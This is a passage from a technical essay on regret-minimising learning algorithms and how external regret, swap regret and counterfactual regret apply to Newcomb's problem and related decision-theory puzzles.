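4. Multiply each option's weight by e raised to the power η × score, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, and return to step 2.

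Options that have paid well gain weight, and no option's weight ever falls to zero, so an option that did badly early on can recover. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound on the algorithm's regret by tracking the sum of all the weights. At the end, that sum is at least as large as the weight of the best option, which is e to the power η × (the best option's total score). But in each round the logarithm of the sum can rise by no more than η × (the learner's expected score) + η²/8, so the sum can become large only if the learner has scored well too. Adding up the rounds and comparing the two limits gives, for K options,

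best total score − learner's expected total score ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), and the right-hand side is then √((T ln K)/2). With two options, and the scores turned back into dollars, the guarantee is

expected external regret ≤ payoff range × √((T ln 2)/2).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also show that no algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee in general, at least when there are many rounds and many options.

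In Newcomb's problem the payoff range is $1,001,000, so the bound on average regret is $1,001,000 × √(ln 2 / 2T). This falls below $1,000 once T exceeds 1,001² × (ln 2)/2, or about 347,000 rounds, which would take about 950 years at one round a day. Until then the bound rules out nothing, because the highest possible average regret is $1,000 a round, which a learner incurs by one-boxing every time. Guaranteeing that the learner one-boxes in fewer than a tenth of the rounds takes a hundred times as many rounds.

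The algorithm's actual regret is somewhat lower than its bound. If the predictor fills the box, both weights grow by the same large factor, so the ratio between them changes only because of the extra $1,000. For a run of 347,000 rounds, η is about 0.004, and each round multiplies the ratio of the two-boxing weight to the one-boxing weight by about 1.000004. By the end of the run, the ratio has risen from 1 to 4, so the learner's probability of one-boxing has fallen from 50 percent to 20 percent. The learner has one-boxed in about 34 percent of all rounds, for an average regret of about $339. The probabilities follow the same path regardless of which boxes the predictor fills.

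The pace is slow because the certain $1,000 is small relative to the million. The learning rate has to be low enough for a problem in which one option might beat the other by $1,001,000 in some rounds and lose by as much in others. Roth observes that adding a constant to every option's payoff leaves regret unchanged. This is true even if the constant differs from round to round, so one could subtract the contents of the opaque box from both payoffs and run the algorithm with a range of $1,000. The bound on average regret would then be below $1,000 from the first round. But this requires already knowing that the options always differ by exactly $1,000, and someone who knows that doesn't need an algorithm to choose between them.

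The formula for η also uses the total number of rounds. A learner that doesn't know this number in advance can lower η gradually as it plays. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for that version is about twice as large, so it takes about four times as many rounds to become informative.

### Regret matching and deliberation

Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes an algorithm with no learning rate to set. After each round, the learner calculates its regret for each option, which is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by always taking that option. It ignores the negative regrets and chooses its next option with probabilities proportional to the positive ones. If no regret is positive, it may choose any option. This is the simplest form of regret matching, and it too is Hannan consistent. Their companion paper, *A General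 Class of Adaptive Strategies* (1999), shows that it belongs to a large family of procedures with that property.

If a regret-matching learner has one-boxed in a fraction f of the rounds so far, its average regret per round for not always two-boxing is f × $1,000. Its average regret for not always one-boxing is −(1 − f) × $1,000, which is never positive. So once the learner has one-boxed, it two-boxes in every later round, and its total external regret never exceeds $1,000. Over 347,000 rounds, multiplicative weights accumulates about $118 million of regret. Yet regret matching has the weaker general guarantee. For two options, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for this kind of weighting is the payoff range times √(2T), about 2.4 times the bound for multiplicative weights. Both bounds describe the worst possible environment, so they are a poor guide to how fast an algorithm learns in Newcomb's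 problem, where one option is always better by the same small amount.

Regret matching resembles the deliberation that Arntzenius recommends for a single decision. His deliberator compares each act with the "status quo", meaning the expected value of acting on their present mix of inclinations. They must raise their credence only in acts that beat the status quo, and must raise their total credence in such acts. A regret-matching learner likewise gives probability only to options that beat its own average earnings. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that all the better options get a share, whereas most earlier procedures concentrated almost entirely on the best one. The amounts also correspond in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing beats the status quo by $1,000 times the deliberator's credence in one-boxing, and beats the learner's average earnings by $1,000 times the learner's frequency of one-boxing.

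The learner uses payoffs accumulated over past rounds, while the deliberator, who has no past rounds, uses their current credences about what is in the box, which shift as they deliberate. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an evenly divided deliberator has a credence of one half that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. As they lean towards two-boxing, they become more confident that the box is empty, and once they are certain of two-boxing, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. Each adjustment is towards the act that looks better at the time, yet the deliberator's expected payoff falls by about $400,000. A regret-matching learner that meets a strategy-reading predictor has the same fall in its actual earnings when it stops one-boxing. It has no regret-based reason to return to one-boxing, because regret compares payoffs only within each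 round.

Arntzenius also gives the adjustment process less importance than the learning theorists do. He calls the step-by-step model a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists, and holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium already. A learner earns money while it is still adjusting, so the speed of adjustment matters.

### What the environment must not see

All these guarantees assume that the environment moves without seeing the learner's random draw. Roth builds this into the protocol by assigning the learner the average loss under its current probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell assume that the players' choices in each round are independent given the history.

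Blum and Mansour show that a learner that never randomises between two options can have an average external regret of at least 1/2, however long it plays. If the environment always assigns a loss of 1 to the option the learner is about to take and 0 to the other, the learner's total loss after T rounds is T. The learner took one of the options in at most half of those rounds, so always taking that option would have given a total loss of at most T/2.

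A predictor that tracks the actual choice also violates the assumption, but the guarantee still holds in Newcomb's problem. For the same box contents, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the draw was, so the two algorithms above bring average external regret to zero. The guarantee fails when the draw affects which option is better.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a simple example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option, a0, always pays 1/2. The other, a1, pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a0 on this very problem and 0 if it chooses a1, so the agent never receives the 1. They designed the example as a difficulty for standard Bayesian decision theory, because an agent that chose deterministically and knew what each option was worth would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option.

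Suppose a learner faces this offer repeatedly and takes a1 in a fraction f of the rounds. It earns 1/2 whenever it takes a0 and nothing otherwise, which averages (1 − f)/2. With payoffs held fixed, always taking a0 would have earned 1/2. Always taking a1 would have earned 1 in each round where the learner took a0, for an average of 1 − f. The learner's average external regret is the larger of these two figures minus its own earnings:

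| Fraction of rounds taking a1 | Learner earns | Always a0 | Always a1 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The regret is smallest at f = 1/2, where it is still 1/4, so no learner can be Hannan consistent here. The learner with the least regret earns half as much as one that always takes a guaranteed payoff of 1/2.

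Private randomness removes the difficulty. Suppose the environment runs the agent's program separately, with its own random numbers, and sets the value of a1 from that run. If the agent takes a1 with probability 1/2, then a1 has value 1 half the time, independently of the agent's actual draw. Both options are worth 1/2 on average, and the agent also receives 1/2 on average, so its average regret is zero. The same condition determined the value of a mixed decision in Plommer's game-show example.

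Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in private. To predict an agent's random choice, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact content of any video feed or hardware random number generator the program uses. But they can imagine an agent with no private randomness, and they are uneasy about a theory of rational learning that relies on such cases being rare at present. They also think it implausible that rationality should *require* anyone to randomise.

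### Low regret and low reward

Their main objection applies even when private randomness is available. In an appendix on regret, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem with a strategy-reading predictor. If p is the learner's probability of one-boxing, the options are worth

one-boxing: 1/4 + p/2

two-boxing: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4.

The term p/2 plays the part of the million, since it grows with the predictor's confidence that the learner will one-box. The term p/4 is the bonus for taking both boxes. The learner takes both with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

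1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

Two-boxing is never worse than one-boxing, so the regret is the value of two-boxing minus this reward:

p/4 − p(1 − p)/4 = p²/4.

Both expressions rise steadily as p goes from 0 to 1.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
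| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A learner that minimises external regret must therefore move towards p = 0, where its reward is lowest. The competitive ratio, another common measure, divides the value of the best option by the learner's reward. It leads to the same choice because it is 1 at p = 0 and 4/3 at p = 1.

The bonus in this version shrinks to nothing as p falls, while the original problem's bonus is fixed at $1,000, but the conflict occurs in both. If a strategy-reading predictor fills the original box with probability p, the expected reward is $1,000 + p × $999,000 and the expected regret is p × $1,000, so both again increase with p.

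In a further variant, Oesterheld and colleagues drop the bonus, so both options are worth 1/4 + p/2 and every learner has zero regret. External regret therefore cannot distinguish a constant two-boxer, whose reward is 1/4, from a constant one-boxer, whose reward is 3/4. Arntzenius's theory can distinguish them, because his rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest utility. Since the two options are always worth the same, every credence in one-boxing is an equilibrium, and the rule selects certainty of one-boxing. He allows for predictors that respond to credences, provided they respond continuously, as this one does.

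The problem also arises when no option dominates. Oesterheld and colleagues mention actions that pay well only if the learner rarely takes them. Suppose a risky option pays 1 in rounds where the learner's chance of taking it is at most 10 percent, and 0 in all other rounds, while a safe option always pays 1/2. A learner that keeps its chance at exactly 10 percent earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55 a round. Its average regret is 0.45, since the risky option would have paid 1 every time. To eliminate that regret, it has to exceed 10 percent in at least half of the rounds, which lowers the risky option's average payoff to 1/2 or less. The learner's own average earnings are then at most 0.50.

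Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that minimising regret is the wrong requirement for a rational learner, and they propose a different one, under which learners come to one-box. Others keep regret but change what it holds fixed. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls external regret "inadequate for adaptive adversaries" and uses policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have responded to the comparator. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) constructs a case in which a learner has no external regret over T rounds but a policy regret of T − 1.

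Two-boxers can reply to the appendix by pointing out that in every row of the table, two-boxing is worth at least as much as one-boxing. The reward rises from row to row because the predictor is more generous to learners with a higher p, but the predictor fills the box before the learner acts, so the act doesn't cause the extra reward. A learner with p = 1 earned 3/4 in a situation where 1 was available, and on this view its regret of 1/4 correctly measures how much reward it lost through its choice.

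The reply is convincing about the act the learner finally draws, but less convincing about p. In the learning protocol, the learner sets its probabilities before the environment moves, and a strategy-reading predictor responds to them. The value of p therefore affects what is in the box, and a causal decision theorist who could choose p directly would choose 1. A two-boxer can answer, in the spirit of Arntzenius's view of mixed decisions, that people do not choose p, which only describes how inclined they are to one-box. But a learning algorithm does set its own probabilities, so Arntzenius would regard it as facing a different decision problem.

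## Swap regret and the choices it faults

External regret compares a learner only with constant play, so it can miss a mistake that the learner makes every time it picks a particular option. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the example of telling an investor that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". The advice leaves every other purchase alone. Internal regret is the most a learner could have gained from one replacement of this kind. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for every option at once:

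swap regret = max over f of [x_1(f(a_1)) + … + x_T(f(a_T))] − [x_1(a_1) + … + x_T(a_T)].

Here f is a rule that maps each option to the one to play instead, which may be the same option. The environment's moves are again the same in both brackets.

Swap regret is always at least as large as external regret, which considers only the rules that replace every option with the same one. Swap regret is also never negative, because f may leave every choice unchanged. With K options, swap regret is at most K times internal regret. Some papers, including *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, use the terms "swap regret" and "internal regret" interchangeably.

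The idea of swap regret comes from weather forecasting. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces it to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's work on calibration in the 1990s. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and the same holds for every other percentage. If it rains on only half of the "70 percent" days, the forecaster regrets not having said 50 percent on those days. A comparison with one constant forecast for the whole year could easily miss this error.

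### Two options

With only two options, swap regret finds fault with a learner in the long run exactly when external regret does. Let R₁ be the learner's total regret for not always one-boxing, and R₂ its total regret for not always two-boxing. Always two-boxing would have changed only the rounds in which the learner one-boxed, so R₂ is also the gain from replacing one-boxing with two-boxing. In the same way, R₁ is the gain from the opposite replacement. The best rule makes whichever replacements would have helped, so

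swap regret = max(R₁, 0) + max(R₂, 0).

External regret is the larger of R₁ and R₂. If it is positive, swap regret is at most twice as large; otherwise, swap regret is zero. Average swap regret therefore tends to zero exactly when average external regret tends to zero or below.

In Newcomb's problem, R₂ is $1,000 times the number of one-boxing rounds and R₁ is never positive. Swap regret therefore equals external regret in every round, whatever the predictor does.

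Swap regret can be larger than external regret when each option sometimes looks better than the other. In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, the option not taken would always have paid 1/2 more, so every round adds 1/2 to swap regret. Mixing the options equally halves average external regret but leaves average swap regret unchanged.

### Rock, paper, scissors against a copy

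Once a learner has a third option, it can have no external regret and a great deal of swap regret. Suppose it plays rock, paper, scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its opponent is a perfect choice-tracking predictor that always plays the same move as the learner, so every round is a tie.

Let r, p and s be the fractions of rounds in which the learner plays rock, paper and scissors. The predictor's moves have the same frequencies. With those moves held fixed, constant play would have earned, on average:

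- always rock: s − p
- always paper: r − s
- always scissors: p − r.

These three figures add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero. The learner earns zero, so it has no external regret only if it plays each move equally often. But if it had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock, it would have won every round, so its average swap regret is 1.

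Playing differently does not help, since any sequence of moves ties against this predictor and the same replacement would turn every tie into a win. Randomising does not help either, because the predictor matches whatever move the learner draws.

A strategy-reading predictor that makes its own draw from the learner's probabilities is less of a problem. If the learner plays each move with probability 1/3, the predictor plays rock, paper and scissors about equally often in the rounds where the learner plays rock. Switching to paper would have won about as many of those rounds as it lost, and the same is true of every other replacement, so average swap regret tends to zero.

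However, the learner must randomise within each round. If it rotates through rock, paper and scissors, it plays each equally often overall, but in any one round it plays a single move with probability 1. A predictor that reads its strategy can then match every move, and average swap regret is 1 again.

Some standard learning dynamics have a milder version of this fault. Replicator dynamics are a continuous-time relative of multiplicative weights. A move gains probability when it does better than the player's current average. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) cites a 2024 result that the dynamics eliminate external regret but not swap regret in rock-paper-scissors, even when both players start with the same probabilities. The players' probabilities then stay equal to each other. In the standard game, they circle around 1/3 without settling, unless they start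 there. Each move's probability averages 1/3 over time, which removes external regret. But a player tends to play rock when the opponent is also likely to play rock and unlikely to play scissors, so playing paper in those rounds would have done better.

### Building a learner without swap regret

Blum and Mansour show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs K copies of the algorithm, one for each option. The copy assigned to rock works out what to play in the rounds where the learner would otherwise play rock, and the other copies do the same for their own moves. In each round:

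1. Each copy recommends a probability for every option.
2. The learner finds probabilities p that the recommendations leave unchanged. If it drew an option from p and then let that option's copy redraw the choice, every option would still come up with the probability that p gives it.
3. The learner draws its choice from p.
4. Once the payoffs are known, each copy receives all of them, scaled down by the probability that p gave to the copy's own option.

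The probabilities in step 2 are a stationary distribution, which always exists when there are finitely many options. For example, if the rock copy assigns probability 1 to paper, the paper copy to scissors, and the scissors copy to rock, the only stationary distribution gives each move probability 1/3, because each move must have the same probability as the one its copy selects.

The external-regret guarantee for the rock copy limits how much the learner could have gained by replacing rock with any one other move. The stationary distribution ensures that the copies' scaled payoffs add up to what the learner earns. Blum and Mansour can therefore add the K guarantees to show that the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. The proof weights the same payoffs by each option's probability, so the environment must set those payoffs without seeing the draw. A predictor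 that copies the learner's actual move breaks this condition, so the proof gives no guarantee against it.

Low average swap regret takes longer to achieve than low average external regret. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Blum and Mansour's bound on total swap regret over T rounds with K options grows like √(T K ln K), compared with √(T ln K) for external regret. Bringing average swap regret below ε takes on the order of K ln K / ε² rounds, about K times as many as for external regret. This difference matters far more with a million options than with three.

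In 2023, two groups independently reduced the number of rounds needed. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein found algorithms for which this number grows only as a power of ln K when ε is fixed. That power is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the permitted regret roughly squares the number of rounds. Both groups proved lower bounds showing that something close to this trade-off is unavoidable when there are very many options. The older reduction remains better when there are few options and the permitted regret is small.

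The faster guarantees also apply to regret computed from the learner's average payoff under its probabilities. Blum and Mansour show that total swap regret must grow at least like √(TK) when it is computed from the options the learner actually draws and the environment can react to earlier draws. Dagan and colleagues note that this rules out their exponential improvement in that setting.

More recent work mostly concerns very large sets of options, such as complete plans for a long game. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) considers options made of d yes-or-no components. In some environments, average swap regret falls no faster than 1/(log T)⁶ unless the number of rounds, T, is extremely large relative to d. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) limits the comparison to replacements that are linear functions of a d-dimensional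 strategy. For these, it proves that total regret must grow at least as fast as d√T, which matches the best known guarantee.

### Correlated equilibrium

Swap regret became important in game theory because of its connection to correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator, which Roth compares to a traffic light, draws a combination of moves from a distribution that all the players know, then privately tells each player which move to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by deviating from the recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' moves.

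The mediator can use the record of a repeated game, picking a past round at random and telling each player the move they made in it. A plan to deviate is a rule that assigns a move to each possible recommendation, and a player's average swap regret is the expected gain from the best such rule. If no player's average swap regret exceeds ε, the record is therefore a correlated equilibrium to within ε. Foster and Vohra, and later Hart and Mas-Colell, showed that simple learning procedures converge to the set of correlated equilibria when every player uses them.

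External regret corresponds to a weaker condition, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player who wants to deviate must commit to one move before hearing the recommendation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* shows the difference with a version of rock, paper, scissors that penalises ties. Its figures imply payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie. Suppose one player alternates between scissors and paper while the other alternates between paper and scissors, so that each wins every second round and averages zero. The best constant move, rock, would also have averaged zero, so neither player has external regret. But a player told to play paper can infer that the opponent is playing scissors, and should play rock. Replacing paper with rock gains 2 points in half of the rounds, so average swap regret is 1.

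According to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026), correlated equilibrium satisfies an axiom of rationality, under which players maximise expected utility given their recommendations, while coarse correlated equilibrium violates it. Coarse correlated equilibrium still gives dominant actions probability 1, because a player could otherwise gain by committing to a dominant action in advance. Two-boxing is dominant, so one-boxing fails even the external-regret criterion.

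Eliminating swap regret also protects a learner from an opponent who knows its algorithm. If the learner has eliminated only external regret, such an opponent can sometimes earn more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. The opponent cannot do so in the long run against a learner with no swap regret.

### Ratifiability in repeated play

Swap regret is the repeated-play form of the ratifiability test. In the formal version that Skyrms gives, U(b | a) is the causal expected utility of option b, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after learning that they will choose a, and a is ratifiable if

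U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every option b.

For a learner's record, the natural substitute for those probabilities is how often the environment made each move in the rounds where the learner chose a. With U calculated from these frequencies,

average swap regret = sum over a of [share of rounds with a] × max over b of [U(b | a) − U(a | a)].

An option that passes the test adds nothing to swap regret, while one that fails adds the amount it fails by, multiplied by how often the learner chose it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails by $1,000 in the learner's record, as it does in Joyce's test for a single decision.

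The literature on correlated equilibrium supports this correspondence. In 1987, Aumann argued that the play in a game forms a correlated equilibrium if the players share the same initial probabilities and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility. Forges and Ray (2024) describe this as a decision-theoretic foundation that does not rely on Nash equilibrium. According to Skyrms, ratifiability is key to the argument, although Aumann did not isolate the concept and had no contact with the philosophers discussing it.

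Skyrms supplies the missing step by supposing that a person will receive some evidence, update on it, and then choose whichever act has the highest expected utility. The person already knows which act they would choose on each possible piece of evidence. Several pieces may lead to the same act. If the act is best given each of them, it is also best given only that one of them has occurred, which is all the person learns from being told "you will choose this act". Every act the person might choose is therefore ratifiable.

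A learner's record has the same structure. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that the timing of a learner's choices reveals information about payoffs, and that removing swap regret means fully using that information. If paper would have done better across the rounds in which the learner played rock, it could have used its own inclination to play rock as a signal to play paper, even if those rounds had little else in common.

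Swap regret differs from ratifiability mainly in using the frequencies that actually occurred rather than the agent's credences. In an example from Blum and Mansour, fair coins determine the losses of N options over T rounds, except that each option in turn has a very slight advantage for one Nth of the rounds. A learner that knows this should always take the favoured option, and each such choice is ratifiable at the time. But in each stretch some other option will probably have done better by luck, so the learner accumulates swap regret of order √(TN log N). Sticking to one option throughout has a slightly worse expected result but swap regret of only about √(T log N). In both cases the average swap regret per round tends to zero as T grows, so the difference matters mainly in short records.

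A record also contains no evidence about options the learner never chose. Someone considering one-boxing for the first time can ask how it would look once chosen, but a learner that has always two-boxed has no one-boxing rounds to examine. Skyrms finds a similar gap in the credences of an agent that is certain it will maximise causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must already be certain that it will two-box. Probabilities conditional on one-boxing are then undefined, so EDT has no value for one-boxing to compare with CDT's verdict.

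### When the test is no help

Some problems have no ratifiable option. In Skyrms's example of the Mean Demon, a learner loses 50 if it takes the first act and the demon predicted it, 100 if it takes the second and the demon predicted that, and nothing if the demon predicted wrongly. Against a demon that is always right, the learner loses 50 or 100 in every round and would have lost nothing by taking the other act. Its swap regret therefore equals its losses, and it minimizes both, at 50 a round, by always taking the first act. External regret gives worse guidance here, because it is lowest, at about 33 a round, when the learner takes the first act two-thirds of the time and loses about 67 a round.

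Skyrms notes that a ratifiable act exists if the agent can randomise at no cost and the draw is uncorrelated with the demon's prediction. If the demon makes its own draw from the same probabilities, and the agent takes the first act with probability 2/3, each act has an expected loss of about 33, so the agent has no reason to switch. But randomising might be expensive, or the demon might predict its outcome, as the copying predictor does in rock, paper, scissors. Skyrms therefore holds that nobody is entitled to assume that a ratifiable act exists.

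In other problems a ratifiable option exists but pays badly. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses among the three shells from Gallow's paper. F pays a certain $1, while choosing G or H pays $9 when the other holds $10. Each choice of G or H therefore adds $1 to swap regret, and choosing F adds none, so a learner without swap regret must take F in almost every round and earn about $1 per round. A learner that takes each shell a third of the time averages $6.33. It has no external regret, because always taking G or always taking H would also have averaged $6.33, but its average swap regret is about $0.67. Meeting the stricter standard of no swap regret thus earns the learner over $5 less per round than this mix.

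## Counterfactual regret in game trees and bandit problems

A complete plan for a hand of poker must specify a decision for every combination of cards and bets that might come up, so there are far too many plans for an algorithm to keep a separate regret for each. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) instead defines a separate regret for each decision point, called counterfactual regret.

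### Regret at each decision point

A game tree has a branch for every move by a player or by chance, and a payoff at the end of every path. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. At the first bet in poker, for example, all the deals that give a player the same cards belong to one information set, because the player cannot see the opponent's hand. The player must use the same choice probabilities at every position in the set.

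For an information set I, let u_t(a) be the player's expected payoff in round t from reaching I and taking action a there, and let u_t be the expected payoff from reaching I and using the player's actual probabilities. Let w_t be the probability that the other players and chance would lead to I if the player did everything possible to get there. Then

counterfactual regret at I = max over a of the average over rounds of w_t × [u_t(a) − u_t].

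The weight w_t leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I. To see why, suppose a player can stay out of a game for a sure $1 or enter it. Someone who enters gets nothing with probability 0.7, and otherwise chooses between left, which pays $10, and right, which pays nothing. A player who always stays out, and would go right if the choice came up, earns $1 a round. Entering and going left would have earned $3 a round on average, so the player's external regret is $2 a round. But changing only one of the two choices wouldn't help, because entering and going right earns nothing, and planning to go left makes no difference to someone who stays out.

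Counterfactual regret reveals the mistake because it is calculated as if the player enters. At the second decision it is 0.3 × $10 = $3. Once the player responds to this regret by changing the plan from right to left, entering is worth $3, so there is regret at the first decision too.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average external regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at all the information sets (here, $2 against $3). A learner can therefore run regret matching separately at each information set, and if every local regret tends to zero, so does the total. This method is called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Its bound on average regret is proportional to the number of information sets and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

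Zinkevich and colleagues ran the algorithm on a simplified form of two-player Texas Hold'em with about 1.6 trillion positions, a hundred times as many as earlier methods had handled. The algorithm played two billion rounds against itself, which took less than 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent in the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who folds every hand.

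The theorem requires perfect recall, which means that players never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them.

### The predictor as the first player

In the natural tree for Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves first and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The chooser then faces one of two positions without knowing which, so there is a single information set. Every path leads to it, so its weight is 1. Because the chooser has only one decision to change, counterfactual regret equals expected external regret, which is $1,000 times the average probability of one-boxing. A learner that uses CFR in this tree learns to two-box.

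The calculation changes only the player's own moves, first in reaching the information set and then in acting there. The other players keep the strategies they used in that round, so despite the word "counterfactual", the calculation does not allow for what the predictor would have done if the player had chosen differently. If a predictor reads the chooser's strategy and fills the box with probability equal to the chooser's probability of one-boxing, the calculation keeps that probability fixed when it works out what two-boxing would have paid.

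Switching from causal to evidential reasoning inside this tree makes no difference. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines a CDT-style and an EDT-style equilibrium for a single player moving through a tree, and shows that the two coincide unless some path visits the same information set more than once. If the predictor's move is a chance event with a fixed probability, the player two-boxes under both kinds of equilibrium. EDT recommends one-boxing in the philosophers' version because the act is evidence about what is in the box, but this tree contains no link between the act and the contents.

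### A prediction made by running the chooser

One way to predict a choice accurately is to run the chooser's own decision procedure. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal argues that anyone who wants to treat Newcomb's problem as a serious paradox should at least hint at how such accurate predictions could arise without simulation or backward causation. A predictor that uses simulation need not be perfect, and Neal imagines a careless assistant who introduces errors after an accurate simulation has finished.

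The tree now begins with a choice inside the simulation. If the simulated chooser takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box; otherwise it stays empty. The real choice follows. Since the chooser cannot tell a simulated choice from a real one, the simulation and both possible real positions form one information set, and every path goes through it twice. Game theorists call this absentmindedness. If the chooser one-boxes with probability p at each visit, with independent draws, the expected payoff is

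p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000 + p × $999,000,

the same as against a strategy-reading predictor that fills the box with probability p.

What a constant two-boxer would have gained by one-boxing depends on which visits change:

| Visit at which the choice changes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | $1,000,000 |
| Real choice only | −$1,000 |
| Both | $999,000 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, attach the two decision theories to these different changes. On their account, an EDT reasoner who considers acting differently assumes the same change at every visit, because acting differently now is evidence of acting differently at the others. The two-boxer's regret is then $999,000. A CDT reasoner changes only the present visit, because the present choice does not cause the other one. The regret then depends on s, the chooser's credence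 that the present visit is the simulation:

gain from one-boxing now = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000.

At s = 1/2 this is $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same figure for the advantage of one-boxing. The advantage is positive whenever s exceeds 1/1,001, about 0.1 percent. A causal decision theorist who takes seriously the possibility of being simulated then has a causal reason to one-box, if a simulated chooser cares about the real one's money.

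Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction even without a literal simulation, because the prediction matches what the chooser does. A two-boxer has good grounds to reject this, since a predictor that only asks whether someone studies philosophy doesn't create a second chooser whose act could fill the box.

### How likely one is to be the simulation

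The right value of s is controversial when the predictor is less accurate. In a version by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the chooser and acts on the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. It is therefore right 75 percent of the time, and one-boxers average $750,000 while two-boxers average $251,000.

A chooser who cannot tell whether the present choice is simulated must divide their credence among three situations: the real choice after heads, the real choice after tails, and the simulation after tails. "Halfers" give heads and tails a credence of 1/2 each and split the tails half equally between its two situations, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" give all three situations the same credence because they occur equally often, so s is 1/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone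 wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), there is a single natural way to assign such probabilities if no information set can recur on the same path.

With the usual prizes, one-boxing at the present visit gains $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder, so both one-box. If the large prize is only $2,500, one-boxers average $1,875 and two-boxers $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT still expects to gain about $167 by one-boxing, but a halfer who follows CDT expects to lose $125 by one-boxing and takes both boxes.

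A result by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues explains the thirder's success here. They show that a thirder's value for an action, multiplied by the expected number of visits, gives the rate at which the expected payoff changes as that action becomes slightly more probable at every visit. In the 75 percent version, there are 1.5 visits on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT already counts the change at every visit, so it needs different credences, and Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues pair it with a form of halving.

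Even with thirding, one-visit regret can be zero when the chooser has made a large mistake. Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser twice and fills the box only if the chooser takes one box both times. A constant two-boxer would gain nothing by one-boxing in one simulation, because they would still take both boxes in the other, and would lose $1,000 by one-boxing in reality. So the two-boxer has no one-visit regret, although one-boxing at every visit would have earned $999,000 more. A constant one-boxer has no one-visit regret either.

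If the chooser is a thirder, an optimal strategy always passes the one-visit test, but a very bad strategy may pass it too. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma against a forgetful twin, whose behaviour they can model as the result of six simulations of the chooser. The best probability of cooperating is about 0.88, which passes the test. A probability of about 0.36 also passes, although it has the lowest expected payoff. The every-visit test is stricter. When the chooser has only one information set, as in the simulated Newcomb's problem, only optimal strategies pass it.

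Cooper and colleagues also find that the approach can fail if the predictor's behaviour jumps as the chooser's probabilities change. In some such cases, no reasonable set of credences about being a simulation makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

### Regret for a player who forgets

The simulation tree lacks perfect recall, so the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues does not cover it. Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) explain why in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*. Regret matching still removes the regret at each information set, but when players forget, the sum of those regrets may no longer bound their total regret.

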